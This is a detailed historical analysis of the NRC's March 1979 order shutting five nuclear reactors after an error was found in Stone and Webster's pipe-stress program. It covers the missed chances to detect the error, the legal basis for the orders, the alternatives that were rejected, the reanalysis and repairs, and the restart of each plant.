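The 1974 review at Beaver Valley could not have caught the wrong formula because Stone and Webster used the program that contained it, though the review could have caught a misplaced support or a wrong dimension. To find the error, somebody had to run the same pipe through a program that worked differently, and the firm had little reason to do that for a finished design until it wanted to alter the pumps.

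In December of the same year, Regulatory Guide 1.92 offered an easier way to find the error, since its list of acceptable methods implied that some firms might have been using others. But the NRC did not check the older plants against it. The NRC later told Hart that some of the old techniques had been "accepted practice to a portion of the nuclear industry" and were "clearly unacceptable today". Stone and Webster adopted a program that followed the newer practice but did not revisit the older plants' results.

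By then the NRC also had nearly ready a set of standard problems for testing pipe-stress programs. Brookhaven's first problems included a complete two-loop reactor coolant system in an earthquake. According to the NRC, a draft request asking companies for information was available in January 1978, nine months before Stone and Webster warned the station manager. Running PSTRESS on the coolant-system problem might have exposed the error if the problem applied shaking in more than one direction at once.

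One of the missed chances came in the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. It was the US government's first large attempt to estimate how likely severe reactor accidents were, and it used Surry as its model of a pressurized water reactor. As part of the study, reviewers of the plant's design looked at how its engineers had combined earthquake forces from different directions. The NRC quoted their conclusion to Hart: the method was "not correct" but "leads to conservative results".

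The program added loads with their signs, but the reviewers believed that the designers had used absolute summation, which errs on the safe side, so they had no reason to worry about the plant. They had correctly identified the faulty step in the calculation but misjudged the direction of the error. One test case with two opposing loads would have shown which kind of addition the program performed.

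The reviewers examined 30 items for earthquake resistance and judged 25 adequate. They lacked the information to judge the other five, which included the switchgear and the nozzles of the reactor coolant pumps. For three items, including the pumps that inject water at low pressure after an accident, they expected no failure but found less margin than usual because of errors in the stress calculations or weaknesses in the tests. Surry's owner made no earthquake-related modifications as a result of the study.

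At the June briefing, Larry Shao of the NRC's staff defended the agency's practice of auditing calculations without repeating them. He said that the staff would have liked to do detailed reviews, but that redoing the calculations for one plant would cost millions of dollars and the industry had hundreds of people working on earthquake analysis. These are good reasons not to repeat a plant's entire analysis, but they do not explain the missed chances, since the NRC could have asked Stone and Webster for the formula, or for the answer to a small test problem, at very little cost.

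By then the NRC knew that Stone and Webster was not alone in making the mistake. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky could find no justification for the method and was puzzled that so many expert organisations had made the same mistake. Shao replied that dynamic analysis had been new, that engineers had been trying different methods, and that the agency had taken no position before 1972. Another staff member, Darrell Eisenhut, thought specialists had probably picked up ideas from one another. If so, agreement between two firms' programs was weaker evidence that they were correct than it looked, because both could contain the same mistake.

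### Whether Stone and Webster reported it in time

Federal rules (10 CFR Part 21) require companies that supply nuclear plants to tell the NRC about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. Dingell had asked whether Stone and Webster had discovered and reported the error promptly enough. Hendrie replied on 27 June 1979 that the NRC was "troubled by the length of time" involved. Its Office of Inspection and Enforcement had made a special inspection in May to investigate a possible violation of Part 21, and Hendrie promised to send Dingell the report when available.

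It is unclear whether the inspectors found a violation. The NRC did not mention their inspection when it answered Hart's question about delays, though its responses include information from as late as October. Two NRC inspectors visited Stone and Webster's offices from 7 to 11 May, but for a different inspection, of purchasing and record-keeping. The NRC's *Notice of Deviation* from that visit cites the firm for failing to keep duplicates of several documents in its records centre, including the one on earthquake analysis of pipes with SHOCK 3.

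A judgement under Part 21 would have depended largely on when Stone and Webster understood what it had found. By 6 December 1978 the firm had supplied the information on which Duquesne Light based its statement that the two programs combined loads differently and that all the plant's computerised pipe analysis used the older method. A firm trying to hide the problem would hardly have volunteered that. But it had both programs and the engineers who used them, so it was much better placed than the NRC to see that "more conservative" was the wrong description of the difference. Hendrie's account to Dingell allowed for either reading. The chairman wrote that the existence of the error "or at least its significance" had not been evident for some time.

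## The order: evidence, alternatives and legal power

When Denton signed the orders on 13 March 1979, he had new stress results for only some of the pipes at one of the five reactors, Beaver Valley 1. Some of those stresses exceeded the allowable limits. For the other four reactors, he knew that Stone and Webster had used the faulty program, but not what stresses a correct program would calculate.

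### From one plant to five

In the Surry orders, Denton explained why the problem at Beaver Valley raised concern about Surry. NRC staff had asked Stone and Webster whether Surry had the same problem. The firm replied that it had used the same revision of the same program for both plants, so "a similar problem may be anticipated". Denton cited no other evidence about Surry's pipes.

The shared program was good evidence that Surry's designers had also added earthquake loads wrongly. It was weaker evidence of how much the error mattered, which depended on how many of the plant's safety lines the designers had analysed with the program, how many of those lines had the bends that let loads cancel, and how much margin each line had.

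The Beaver Valley results were also an unrepresentative sample. The NRC's order for that plant said the staff who went to Boston looked at "some of the piping systems of principal potential concern". Engineers who start with the pipes that worry them most will usually find a higher rate of problems than exists in the plant as a whole. This was a sensible way to use three days to find out whether the problem was real, but it couldn't reliably show how widespread the problem was. Denton nevertheless drew a conclusion about its extent. The NRC told Senator Hart that the early recalculations had made the problem appear widespread, and that Denton had judged it serious enough to recommend shutting down all the affected units.

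The staff overestimated how much of Maine Yankee's piping was affected. Kenneke (1979), in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, told the NRC's commissioners how much work had to be redone as of 12 April. Beaver Valley had 69 affected piping systems, FitzPatrick needed 95 computer analyses and Surry needed 48, but Maine Yankee needed only five. The NRC eventually listed 19 affected lines at Maine Yankee and noted that it had first thought the program was used extensively there.

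Stone and Webster could presumably have counted those lines from its design files without recalculating anything. The NRC had asked the firm on 8 March to identify the affected systems. If Denton had waited a few more days for a full answer, he might have had grounds to treat Maine Yankee differently. But a few lines are enough to cause an accident if they carry the reactor's coolant or its emergency water.

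Denton also had general reasons to expect the pipes to be stronger than the calculations suggested. He listed these reasons for a congressional subcommittee on 21 March, in testimony that Kenneke attached to the memorandum. Designers assumed that vibrations would die away more slowly than they really do, and did so separately for the building, the structures inside it and the equipment. Steel suppliers delivered metal stronger than the specified minimum, because customers could reject anything weaker. Designers also often used a larger standard pipe or beam than the analysis required.

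One item on the list is hard to reconcile with the orders. Denton testified that even identical backup systems may not shake identically in an earthquake, because they stand in different parts of the building, so the loss of one need not mean the loss of both. Eight days earlier he had shut down the plants because an earthquake might disable several systems together. The two statements are compatible, since both describe possibilities, but his testimony makes the danger cited in the orders less alarming.

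Denton also told the subcommittee that nobody normally calculated the total of these margins, because the analysis would cost more than it saved. The NRC therefore had good general reasons to think that many of the pipes would hold, but it had no figure for the total margin to compare with the excess stresses at Beaver Valley.

### The text of the orders

Each order identifies the licensee and its licence, then gives Denton's findings and the instructions. The Beaver Valley and Surry orders share most of their wording, but their central findings differ slightly. For Beaver Valley, Denton found that the potential for serious harm in an earthquake "is sufficiently widespread" that the protection from redundant safety systems "may be compromised". For Surry, he wrote that the potential "could be sufficiently widespread".

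The verb changed because the evidence differed. Denton had seen results from Beaver Valley, and he stated that the potential for damage there was widespread, leaving open only whether it would defeat the backup systems. For Surry, he treated both as possibilities. He still concluded that public health and safety required that the reactors at both plants not run.

| | Beaver Valley 1 | Surry 1 | Surry 2 |
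|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the plant's own pipes | Partial recalculation | Same program revision as Beaver Valley | Same program revision as Beaver Valley |
| Potential for serious harm | "is sufficiently widespread" | "could be sufficiently widespread" | "could be sufficiently widespread" |
| State when the order was issued | Licensee had suspended operation | Running | Shut down for steam generator repairs |
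| Immediate instruction | Cold shutdown within 48 hours | Cold shutdown within 48 hours | Remain shut down |

All three are orders to show cause, which means that the licensee had to explain why the NRC should not do what it proposed. Denton asked each licensee for three explanations:

1. Why it should not reanalyse the pipes in all potentially affected safety systems, using a program that did not add the loads algebraically.
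2. Why it should not make any modifications that the reanalysis showed to be necessary.
3. Why the reactor should not stay shut down until it had done both.

Under an order of this kind, a reactor would ordinarily keep running while its owner prepared a reply. Denton instead made the shutdown effective immediately, "pending further Order of the Commission". The order had no expiry date.

An earlier draft of Denton's covering letter to Surry's owner, Virginia Electric and Power, described the orders as requiring the company to perform analyses or modifications before it could get approval to restart. The final version described them as requiring the company to "show cause" why it should not perform them. The final wording matches the legal form better, but the draft described the company's position more accurately.

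Under the order, the licensees had 48 hours to bring the reactors to cold shutdown and twenty days to answer, so the reactors had to be cold long before an answer was due, whatever the answer. The Associated Press story in the Fort Myers News-Press confused the two deadlines. It said the plants had to shut down within 48 hours unless the utilities could prove that their pipes would withstand earthquakes, and reported Denton as saying they had no chance of doing so in time.

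The licensees met the deadline. On 14 March they confirmed by telephone that they had the orders and gave times for reaching cold shutdown, according to the chronology that the NRC sent to Congressman Dingell. All the plants were due to be at or below 200°F (93°C) by 10:40 p.m. on 15 March. Duquesne Light, Beaver Valley's owner, gave the instruction for cold shutdown before the NRC made its final decision. The plant's offsite safety review committee had recommended it after seeing Stone and Webster's results.

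Each licensee had to answer in writing under oath or affirmation. If it failed to answer in time, Denton would suspend activities under its licence without further notice. The licensee "or any interested person" could request a hearing within the same twenty days, so local residents and antinuclear groups had the same right to request one as the utility.

The hearing would have been limited to whether operation should stop until the licensee had reanalysed the pipes with an appropriate program and brought the system back within the ASME code. A utility could have argued at the hearing that its reactor was safe enough to run in the meantime. An opponent of the plant would have found it hard to argue there that the reactor should close for good, or that some other part of its design was also unsound.

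Denton set two conditions for a restart. The licensee had to reanalyse all the affected safety systems and show that they met General Design Criterion 2, the NRC's rule on withstanding earthquakes and other natural events. It also had to correct any components it found that did not meet the ASME code. Neither condition referred to how likely an earthquake was, so the licensee could not satisfy them by showing that the risk of running the plant was small.

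### Who had to prove what

Once the NRC had shown that the old calculations were unreliable, the licensees had to replace them. The NRC never had to show that a particular pipe would break. Kenneke, acting director of the NRC's policy evaluation office, told the commissioners that the utilities had pressed the staff to say what results would be acceptable. The staff answered that the licensees had to prove that any analysis or repair they proposed was valid.

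This put the burden of proof on the owners, as it had been when they first applied for their licences, because part of the evidence behind those licences was no longer valid. The same reasoning supports treating all five reactors alike, since the old calculations were no better at Surry than at Beaver Valley. It does not settle whether a reactor should shut down while its owner corrects the evidence. To decide that, the NRC needed to judge how dangerous it would be to keep the reactor running in the meantime, and it had little evidence on that question.

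The Power Authority of the State of New York, which owned FitzPatrick, challenged the order on this second point. On 30 March, when it had completed only 14 of its 95 computer analyses, it asked the NRC to rescind the order immediately. It argued that running the reactor posed no undue risk, that the region around the site had few earthquakes, that the shutdown was doing harm and that boiling water reactors in Japan had performed well in earthquakes.

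The request failed, and the order stayed in force until August. The authority's argument about the region required a detailed study of the ground at the site, and Kenneke understood that the authority was not doing that work. The Japanese evidence was relevant to whether such plants are generally robust, but it could not show that FitzPatrick's pipes had been properly designed, because the error was in one American firm's computer program.

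Maine Yankee's owner instead redid the five analyses, reported that the pipes needed no modifications and asked for permission to operate. The staff began reviewing this answer, which was the kind the order was designed to produce.

It is unclear whether anyone formally asked for a hearing. The law firm Sheldon, Harmon, Roisman & Weiss wrote to the NRC on 19 March, but its letter requested all the agency's documents on the discrepancy between the programs. The twenty days for requesting a hearing ended on 2 April. Ten days later, Kenneke still treated a hearing as possible, but his estimates of when the plants could restart assumed there would be none.

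The utilities apparently worried that new hardware would count as a modification of the plant and so require a hearing before restart, which could keep a reactor shut much longer. Kenneke thought this helped explain why they responded to high stresses with more detailed calculations instead of stronger supports. In some earlier cases, licensees had strengthened supports to avoid further analysis. The right to a hearing, which is supposed to protect licensees from an arbitrary regulator, may have discouraged them from making a simple repair in this case.

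### The power to act before a hearing

Denton cited the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and Parts 2 (procedure) and 50 (reactor licences) of the NRC's regulations. 10 CFR 2.202, the rule in Part 2 that governs such orders, allowed NRC staff to make a proposed action effective immediately if they found that public health, safety or interest required it, or that the licensee had wilfully broken the rules. Nobody accused these utilities of a wilful violation, so Denton relied on the first ground, and his orders used nearly the same words as the rule.

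The standard required a reason for acting immediately but did not specify how much evidence the reason needed or how probable the harm had to be. An official who knew of a confirmed error but had only an uncertain estimate of its effects therefore had considerable freedom either to act or to wait.

In 1992 the NRC amended the rule to let licensees challenge the immediate effect of an order separately from the order itself, on the ground that the agency had relied on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error and lacked adequate evidence. The Beaver Valley order would have been fairly easy to defend against such a challenge, because it rested on recalculated stresses above the limit. The Surry orders would have been harder, but the NRC could have pointed out that the plant's designer expected a similar problem there.

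### Lower power, an earthquake watch and more staff

Witnesses for Stone and Webster told congressional committees that the NRC had safe alternatives to a shutdown. Dingell raised three of them with Hendrie in a letter of 23 March, and Hendrie rejected all three in his reply of 27 June.

The first alternative was to run the reactors at lower power. Hendrie answered that this would reduce the energy stored in the core but leave the temperatures and pressures in the systems unchanged. The pipes would be under the same stress, so an earthquake would be just as likely to break them. This is correct, but Hendrie did not discuss how lower power would help if an accident did happen. The reactor would produce less heat after it stopped, which would give operators somewhat more time to restore cooling.

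The second alternative was an earthquake watch. Hendrie replied that nobody could accurately forecast the time, place or strength of an earthquake, and that a successful forecast would do little to help the plant withstand it. His first point was enough to reject the idea, but his second is less convincing, because with a day's warning the operators could have cooled the reactor and lowered the pressure in its pipes.

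The third was to put more people on duty. Hendrie thought extra staff would probably make little difference during an earthquake, because the operators already in the control room could shut the reactor down by hand, and it would shut down automatically if the earthquake caused damage. He conceded that they might help afterwards if the damage made it hard to keep the core cool, but said the NRC could not readily establish how much they would help.

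Hendrie added that none of the three would have corrected the possible deficiency in the plants' design. That is true, but a temporary measure only has to keep the danger acceptably low until somebody fixes the defect. The better objection is that none of them would have lowered the danger much.

### Repairs on a schedule

A more serious alternative was to let the plants run while engineers redid the calculations, and to make any repairs during scheduled shutdowns. Devanney argues in *without regard to economic and social*, a blog post critical of the NRC, that any sane comparison of costs and benefits would have favoured this.

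A couple in Virginia made much the same suggestion to President Carter on 18 March 1979. They wrote that an earthquake strong enough to cripple a reactor would kill far more people by bringing down buildings and bridges. They asked whether the government would also halt all driving until the highways were safe, and proposed spreading the repairs over a reasonable period to keep the cost down. In the NRC's June reply, Denton wrote that preventing serious radioactive contamination was essential whether or not the earthquake damaged populated areas. He said the agency was mindful of the economic hardship, but he did not address the proposal to spread out the repairs.

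His answer to their first argument is sound. Deaths from falling buildings do not make a release of radiation less harmful, and the collapsed buildings might make it worse by blocking roads and occupying rescuers. But his answer does not address how much the public should pay to avoid a small chance of such a release over a few months.

The NRC could legally have chosen a repair schedule. Commissioner John Ahearne asked about this on 14 March, the day after the orders, and the agency's lawyers answered in Kenneke's memorandum that the NRC had "great latitude" if it determined that the plants could operate without undue risk. It could set a deadline for the repairs and let each utility choose when to shut down, or postpone the repairs until the next shutdown. It could order repairs to begin at once if workers could do them with the reactor running, or let the reactors run only during periods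 of peak demand.

All of this depended on a finding that the plants could run without undue risk, and the NRC lacked the usual basis for that finding because the original calculations had been discredited. The agency could have tried to rely on the rarity of earthquakes and the unmeasured margins Denton described in his testimony, but its staff did not. Kenneke reported in April that neither the staff nor the licensees were weighing the risk of temporary operation against the cost of continued shutdown, partly because it was extremely difficult to predict what a severe earthquake would do.

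Denton told reporters that the NRC could not consider the economic and social effects of its safety decisions. In a memorandum dated 15 March, two days after the orders, the agency's lawyers were less certain. They found it "by no means clear" whether the Atomic Energy Act allowed the Commission to consider the economy and the general welfare. They thought the Commission had to base its decisions mainly on health and safety, and had neither the authority nor the competence to weigh broad matters such as the country's demand for imported oil.

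But they thought that the Commission could consider cost once its minimum standards adequately protected the public, and could then reject a further safety measure that was very expensive and added little. On this reading, the legal question was whether the shutdown was needed to meet the minimum or went beyond it. For Surry 1, Denton had written that the suspension was needed for "adequate protection of public health and safety". His finding made cost irrelevant, so the decision depended entirely on whether the finding was right.

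### The commissioners' part

According to the chronology, NRC staff arranged on Monday to brief the agency's five commissioners, and on Tuesday Denton proposed the shutdown and the commissioners agreed. The chronology does not describe their discussion. Denton signed the orders himself, but he told Virginia Electric and Power in his covering letter that "the Commission" had issued them.

Ahearne's questions suggest that the commissioners agreed before anyone had examined the alternatives in detail. Besides the legal position, he asked how the shutdown would affect each region's electricity supply and oil use, how far the NRC could relax its standards, and whether utilities could make the repairs at weekends or during refuelling. A decision-maker would normally want these questions answered first, but the written answers arrived four weeks later.

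On 15 March the commissioners met to discuss how testifying to Congress about the orders might affect later litigation. Chilk (1979), in *Commission Determination Regarding Public Disclosure Under the Government in the Sunshine Act*, recorded their decision to keep the transcript from the public. They were concerned because they had just approved the orders and might also have to judge the resulting case if a utility or an opponent asked for a hearing.

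The main precedent was *Pillsbury v. FTC*, a 1966 federal appeals court decision. Members of Congress had questioned Federal Trade Commission officials closely about a case still before them, and the court held that this had deprived the company of a fair hearing. Hendrie's letter to Dingell explained that if Congress forced NRC commissioners to explain or prejudge a pending case, a court could send it back to the agency. A commissioner who seemed in public to have made up his mind could also be disqualified from deciding the case.

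The commissioners therefore had a legal reason to be guarded about the merits of the shutdown just when Congress most wanted an explanation. Hendrie told Dingell that the Commission had tried to avoid the problem while keeping Congress informed, and that its appearances before Congress should not prevent it from acting on later staff recommendations.

The Senate Subcommittee on Nuclear Regulation held the first hearing on 16 March, three days after the orders. *Nuclear powerplant shutdowns* (1979) is the record of that hearing. The subcommittee heard much more testimony about the five plants on 27 March, the day before the accident at Three Mile Island, at a session meant to cover the NRC's budget. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorizations* (1979) is the record of that session.

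A witness in *U.S. Senate Hearing on "Three Mile Island: Thirty Years of Lessons Learned"* recalled that congressmen had called the shutdown "asinine" and "stupid". Devanney quotes Hendrie as joking to a Senate hearing about "shrieks from the Energy Department", and as saying that the NRC had not tried to calculate the cost because its responsibility was safety.

Kenneke raised a possible compromise in April. If the restart dates slipped, the commissioners might ask the staff whether they would at some point be confident enough in the new programs, and have reviewed enough of the results, to recommend letting the reactors run while the remaining work continued. The commissioners heard a status report on 30 May, with Ahearne absent, and took no action (Chilk, 1979, *Briefing on Shutdown*). Kenneke had warned them that they could do little to speed up the work, because its pace depended on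 how fast Stone and Webster's engineers in Boston could get through more than 200 computer runs.

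## Reanalysis, repairs and the return to operation

Before the NRC could accept new stress results for the five plants, it had to confirm that the programs that produced them were reliable. Stone and Webster mostly used NUPIPE, which had exposed the error at Beaver Valley, and SHOCK 3, a later version of the faulty SHOCK 2.

### Checking the replacement programs

The NRC described three checks to Senator Hart. Licensees and their contractors solved standard test problems, or benchmarks, from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Each licensee also submitted a piping problem from its plant with its own solution, and Brookhaven solved the problem again. Finally, NRC staff read the parts of the program listings that contained the formulas.

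The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* gives the results for Maine Yankee. Brookhaven analysed one typical pipe from the plant with another program, EPIPE, and got frequencies, movements, forces and stresses within 10% of those from both SHOCK 3 and NUPIPE. An error like the old one could have produced a much larger gap. In the ADLPIPE example, adding the directions algebraically lowered the total moment by 31%. But one pipe is a limited test, because either formula gives much the same answer for a pipe in which little cancels. The program listing was the better check for this error, because it shows the formula whatever the shape of the pipe.

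The staff confirmed from the listing that SHOCK 3 combined the two horizontal peaks by SRSS and then added the full vertical peak. NUPIPE, as used at Maine Yankee, followed Regulatory Guide 1.92. SHOCK 3 is the more conservative of the two because it gives the absolute sum when there is only one horizontal load.

The NRC's benchmark programme, begun in 1974, had not exposed the error in SHOCK 2 because the programme was intended for new applications, and all five plants were already licensed. The NRC told Congressman Dingell that the programme was meant to verify the computer programs applicants described and to build a list of acceptable ones that would shorten later reviews. Even if the NRC had asked Stone and Webster for benchmark solutions in 1978, the firm would presumably have used the programs it was using for new work, which did not contain the error.

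### A doubt about an older program

On 10 May, while the NRC was reviewing Maine Yankee, the plant's owner reported a second possible error. It said that somebody had found a listing of an early version of SHOCK 1, and that this version might calculate natural frequencies incorrectly. With a wrong frequency, the program reads the pipe's response from the wrong place on the spectrum.

The listing turned out to be of a development version that nobody had used for the plant. But three early working versions, which the engineers now called SHOCK 0, might have used a similar method, and no listing of them was available. Stone and Webster had used SHOCK 0 for about 76 piping problems at Maine Yankee, compared with 39 for SHOCK 2.

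The owner reran ten of the SHOCK 0 problems with the last version of SHOCK 1, which calculated frequencies correctly, and three of those ten with NUPIPE too. The frequencies shifted at random, but every stress stayed within the limit. The NRC let the plant restart on condition that the owner reanalysed the remaining SHOCK 0 problems with NUPIPE within 60 days.

This was a milder response than the one in March, when the NRC shut down Surry because it shared a program with Beaver Valley. The difference is defensible because the sample at Beaver Valley had shown stresses above the limit, while the sample at Maine Yankee had not. But the Maine Yankee sample was small. If eight of the 76 problems had involved stresses above the limit and the owner had picked ten at random, the chance of missing all eight would have been about 30%. The NRC let the reactor run for two months with that uncertainty.

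### More than 200 computer runs

By 12 April the reanalysis was going much more slowly than first planned. Kenneke gave the commissioners new restart dates and described them as a best case that assumed no serious problems in the staff's review, no hearings and no hardware changes.

| Unit | Best case on 12 April | NRC lifted the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | End of April | 24 May 1979 |
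| Beaver Valley 1 | Mid to late May | 8 August 1979 |
| FitzPatrick | Late May or early June | 14 August 1979 |
| Surry 1 | Late May or early June | 22 August 1979 |
| Surry 2 | Out of service for steam generator work | 26 March 1980 |

Maine Yankee was about three weeks late and the next three plants were ten to twelve weeks late. One reason is probably that Kenneke's estimate was based on the number of computer runs, more than 200, while much of the later work was on pipe supports. Engineers had to check every support on a line each time they recalculated the pipe loads, and reanalyse any support whose load had risen above the original design value. FitzPatrick had 989 supports to check, Surry 1 had 1,005 and Beaver Valley 1,060.

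The engineers also had to find out how the pipes and supports had been built. Stone and Webster first spent a good deal of effort making sure that its computer inputs matched the engineering drawings, but the drawings were not always right. In April an NRC inspection at Maine Yankee found supports that differed from their drawings because nobody had updated the drawings after changes during installation. At Surry 1 the engineers worked from drawings that had been checked against the pipes in the plant.

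Surry's owner, Virginia Electric and Power, hired a second firm to help with the reanalysis. According to Stone & Webster's *Revised Report on the Reanalysis of Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1980), 63 of the plant's pipe problems had originally been analyzed with SHOCK 2. Stone & Webster redid 42 of them in Boston, and Nuclear Services Corporation, the California company that had written NUPIPE, redid the other 21.

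### A new model of the soil

Surry and Beaver Valley stand on soil, and their owners asked to change how the calculation treated it. The original designers had represented the soil as springs that absorbed little of the building's energy. They capped its damping at 10% of critical damping, the amount at which a displaced structure returns to rest without oscillating. Denton told Congress in March that studies had shown the real figure could be 30 to 50%. With more damping, the building and the pipes attached to it shake less.

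The NRC agreed in April that the owners could use a newer soil model. On 25 May it approved the results for Surry, on the condition that the engineers increase the earthquake's inertial forces on each pipe by 50% after the program had calculated them. At Surry 1, 56 of the 63 piping problems used the shaking calculated with the new model, and seven used the original shaking.

The change was convenient for the owner. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order* for Surry 1 states that the first recalculations put some stresses above the limit and that the owner recalculated those cases with the soil model. Trying a second method only when the first gives a failing result biases the results toward passing. However, the 56 problems may not all have failed with the original shaking, because Stone and Webster described the soil model as an early decision about the reanalysis as a whole.

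The NRC gave Hart two reasons for allowing it. The original treatment of the soil had been "overly conservative", and the result compared well with current practice. A plant applying for a licence in 1979 had to assume a different response spectrum and different damping values, so the staff checked whether Surry and Beaver Valley were combining the lenient parts of the old and new rules. They found that the original spectrum and damping together gave essentially the same response as the current ones. For the pipes, the original damping was lower than the current value, which made the calculated loads higher.

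These are good reasons, and the 50% increase gave some protection if the soil model was too optimistic. An owner is entitled to use the best available estimate of the shaking to show that a pipe will survive. But the new soil model made it much harder to tell what the old error had done, because correcting the error raised the calculated loads while the new model lowered them. Stone and Webster wrote that the reanalysis showed the old program to have had "no major effect" on the pipes' ability to withstand earthquakes. Its figures cannot establish this, because the firm warned in the same report that the old and new stresses were not comparable. The mass models, the shaking and sometimes the layout of the pipes had all changed. In one low-head safety injection line, the maximum stress fell from 29,290 to 10,733 pounds per square inch. In one auxiliary feedwater line, it rose from 8,568 to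 24,530, against a limit of 27,000.

FitzPatrick and Maine Yankee stand on bedrock, so their owners did not need a soil model. The NRC reviewed the plants' original design earthquakes and building damping, accepted both, and limited the reanalysis to the pipes and supports.

### The first plant back

Maine Yankee's owner told the NRC on 2 April that no modifications were necessary. Eleven days later it reported that two supports in the containment spray system needed work, because the base plates that fixed them to the structure were more flexible than the designers had assumed. Workers had welded two stiffeners to each plate by 19 April. The NRC's *Termination of Order to Show Cause* ended the case on 24 May.

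The draft of that order had included a broader reassurance that the plant could withstand stronger shaking than its designers had planned for. Kennedy (1979), one of the five commissioners, asked Denton in *Proposed Termination of Order to Show Cause (Maine Yankee)* either to delete the statement or to give its basis in the safety evaluation. The final order omits the statement, but it remains in the safety evaluation, where the staff listed the kinds of evidence they had considered, such as material properties and experience of real earthquakes, without giving figures.

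A petition asked the NRC to keep Maine Yankee shut for other reasons, including an unresolved question about uneven loads in a loss-of-coolant accident and the alleged lack of a proper evacuation plan. The NRC replied that the March order concerned the earthquake calculations. Once the owner had resolved those, the plant could restart unless another concern was serious enough on its own to keep it shut. Nobody requested a hearing on the order for Maine Yankee, FitzPatrick or either Surry unit, so the delay that Kenneke thought the utilities feared never happened at these plants.

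### Restarting with work unfinished

By the summer, three owners were asking to run their reactors before they had finished all the work that the March orders required.

In June, Virginia Electric and Power asked the NRC for permission to start Surry 1 immediately. It had finished 29 of about 74 piping problems and 138 of about 873 supports. These totals included some problems that the March order did not cover. The company argued that no pipe of any size would need replacing or repairing. The NRC at first refused, and required the company to complete all the pipe stress analysis before starting the reactor.

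By August that work was complete, as was the work on the supports inside the containment building. Of the 518 supports outside, the company had analysed 80 by late July and found five that needed modification. It then finished 46 more on the emergency cooling, spray and auxiliary feedwater systems. The NRC let it finish the others after the restart, within 60 days. At FitzPatrick, 381 supports remained, all in places workers could reach while the reactor was running.

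The NRC gave similar reasons at both plants. The pipes holding the reactor's coolant were in areas where the analysis was complete, so a failure among the remaining supports could not start a loss-of-coolant accident. Of the supports already checked, only four of the 487 inside containment at Surry 1 and one of the 335 in the inaccessible areas at FitzPatrick had less than twice the strength needed to avoid failure. The NRC also considered an earthquake close to the design basis "very unlikely" within 60 days.

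The NRC's staff could have made the last argument in March, when an earthquake was just as unlikely in any 60-day period. But in March the NRC did not know how many pipes were at risk. By August it had acceptable results for every affected pipe and for the most important supports, so it relied much less on an earthquake being unlikely.

The forecast for the remaining supports was less certain. Surry 2's owner evaluated everything before the unit restarted, and 81 of the 220 supports outside containment needed modification, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order* for that unit. Five in the first 80 may therefore have been a poor guide to the amount of work left at Surry 1. The forecast could still have been right, because the NRC had predicted only that few supports would have less than twice the necessary strength, and a support can need modification without being that weak.

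The NRC attached conditions to the early restarts. If an owner found a seriously weak support, it had to tell the NRC within 24 hours and treat the system as out of action until it had repaired the support or shown that the system would work without it. At FitzPatrick, the owner had to finish the repair within seven days. The owners also promised to shut down the reactors and inspect the pipes after any shaking above 0.01 g, the level at which their instruments began recording. At Surry, that was a seventh of the acceleration in the operating basis earthquake. The owners had concentrated on the stronger design basis earthquake and had not yet shown that everything met the separate limits for the operating basis earthquake.

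Beaver Valley's case differed slightly because its reactor was nearly due for refuelling. In its *Request to Modify the Commission's March 13, 1979 "Order to Show Cause"*, the licensee asked to run the reactor on its remaining six or seven weeks of fuel and alter about two dozen cooling-water supports afterwards. The NRC terminated the order on 8 August. The next day, the staff settled a separate concern about electrical equipment with the company (Rehm, 1979, *Weekly Information Report*). Operators started the chain reaction at 6.17 a.m. on 17 August and connected the generator about four hours later (Spitznogle, 1979, *Operating Data Report*).

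The temporary arrangements at Beaver Valley lasted longer than six or seven weeks. In September 1980, Duquesne Light told the NRC that it was still using the interim criteria to judge newly found differences between the plant and its drawings, and that its promise about 0.01 g still applied.

Surry 1 stayed shut down after the NRC lifted its suspension because inspectors were still concerned about the bolts that anchored supports to concrete, and about whether the plant matched its drawings. The unit started on 25 October, after more than seven months off, once its owner had agreed to a faster schedule for checking all its piping. The company finished analyzing the outside supports in December and promised to complete the modifications by 1 February 1980. The list of letters in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Third partial response to Freedom of Information Act* (1999) shows that the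 NRC and the owner were still discussing Surry 2's startup in late July 1980. FitzPatrick's owner reported in *Pipe Stress Reevaluation Program* that it had met all the commitments in its order.

### What the utilities repaired

Most of the repairs had little to do with the error that closed the plants. The first clear sign came from Surry 1. NRC staff visited Boston in June and found that 11 of Stone and Webster's 42 problems had required changes to hardware. They examined nine of these in detail and told the commissioners that seven came from differences between the plant as built and the plant as drawn, and that they could attribute only one to the way the old program added loads.

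The orders that allowed FitzPatrick and Surry to operate give fuller counts. The FitzPatrick figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order* of 14 August.

| Unit | Pipe problems redone | Needed hardware changes | Changes due to excess earthquake stress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FitzPatrick | 96 | 5 | 1 |
| Surry 1 | 63 | 19 | 4 |
| Surry 2 | 62 | 17 | 7 |
| Total | 221 | 41 | 12 |

Nearly a fifth of the problems led to some change, but only about one in 20 did so because of excess earthquake stress. The other changes dealt with differences between the design and what was built, stress from heat, and differences in how engineers had modelled the pipes.

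The repairs were modest. In its final report on Surry 1, Stone and Webster counted 20 problems that involved hardware changes, one more than in the NRC's order. The owner added, altered or removed 63 supports to bring the pipes within their limits, but did not have to change any pipe. All 84 nozzles the engineers checked were acceptable.

Owners modified other supports because the supports themselves were inadequate. Surry 1 needed changes to 66 of its 487 supports inside containment, only a few of them because of significantly higher loads. FitzPatrick's owner modified 29 of the 608 existing supports it had analysed by August and added nine new ones. At Surry 2, by contrast, higher loads accounted for about half of the modifications inside containment. The NRC did not explain in its order why Surry 2 differed so much from its twin, Surry 1.

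For Beaver Valley, Stone & Webster's *Report on the Reanalysis of Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979) lists results for all 1,060 supports as of 3 August. The new analysis cleared 666, and the owner modified eight. The other 386, more than a third of the total, had at least one load above its original design value, and Stone & Webster accepted them for interim operation after further analysis. For many of these, the firm counted only the pipe's weight and the inertial force of the earthquake, or allowed a snubber a load that it would have to bear only once. The NRC had accepted these terms for a limited period.

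Stone and Webster individually explained seven of the modifications at Beaver Valley. Four made a support match its original design, one strengthened a design that had been marginal from the start, and two dealt with parts that an earthquake would have overstressed. The firm also specified two more snubbers to relieve earthquake stress in the pipes, and a new support beside an existing one to relieve stress in a lug, the small attachment that joins a pipe to its support.

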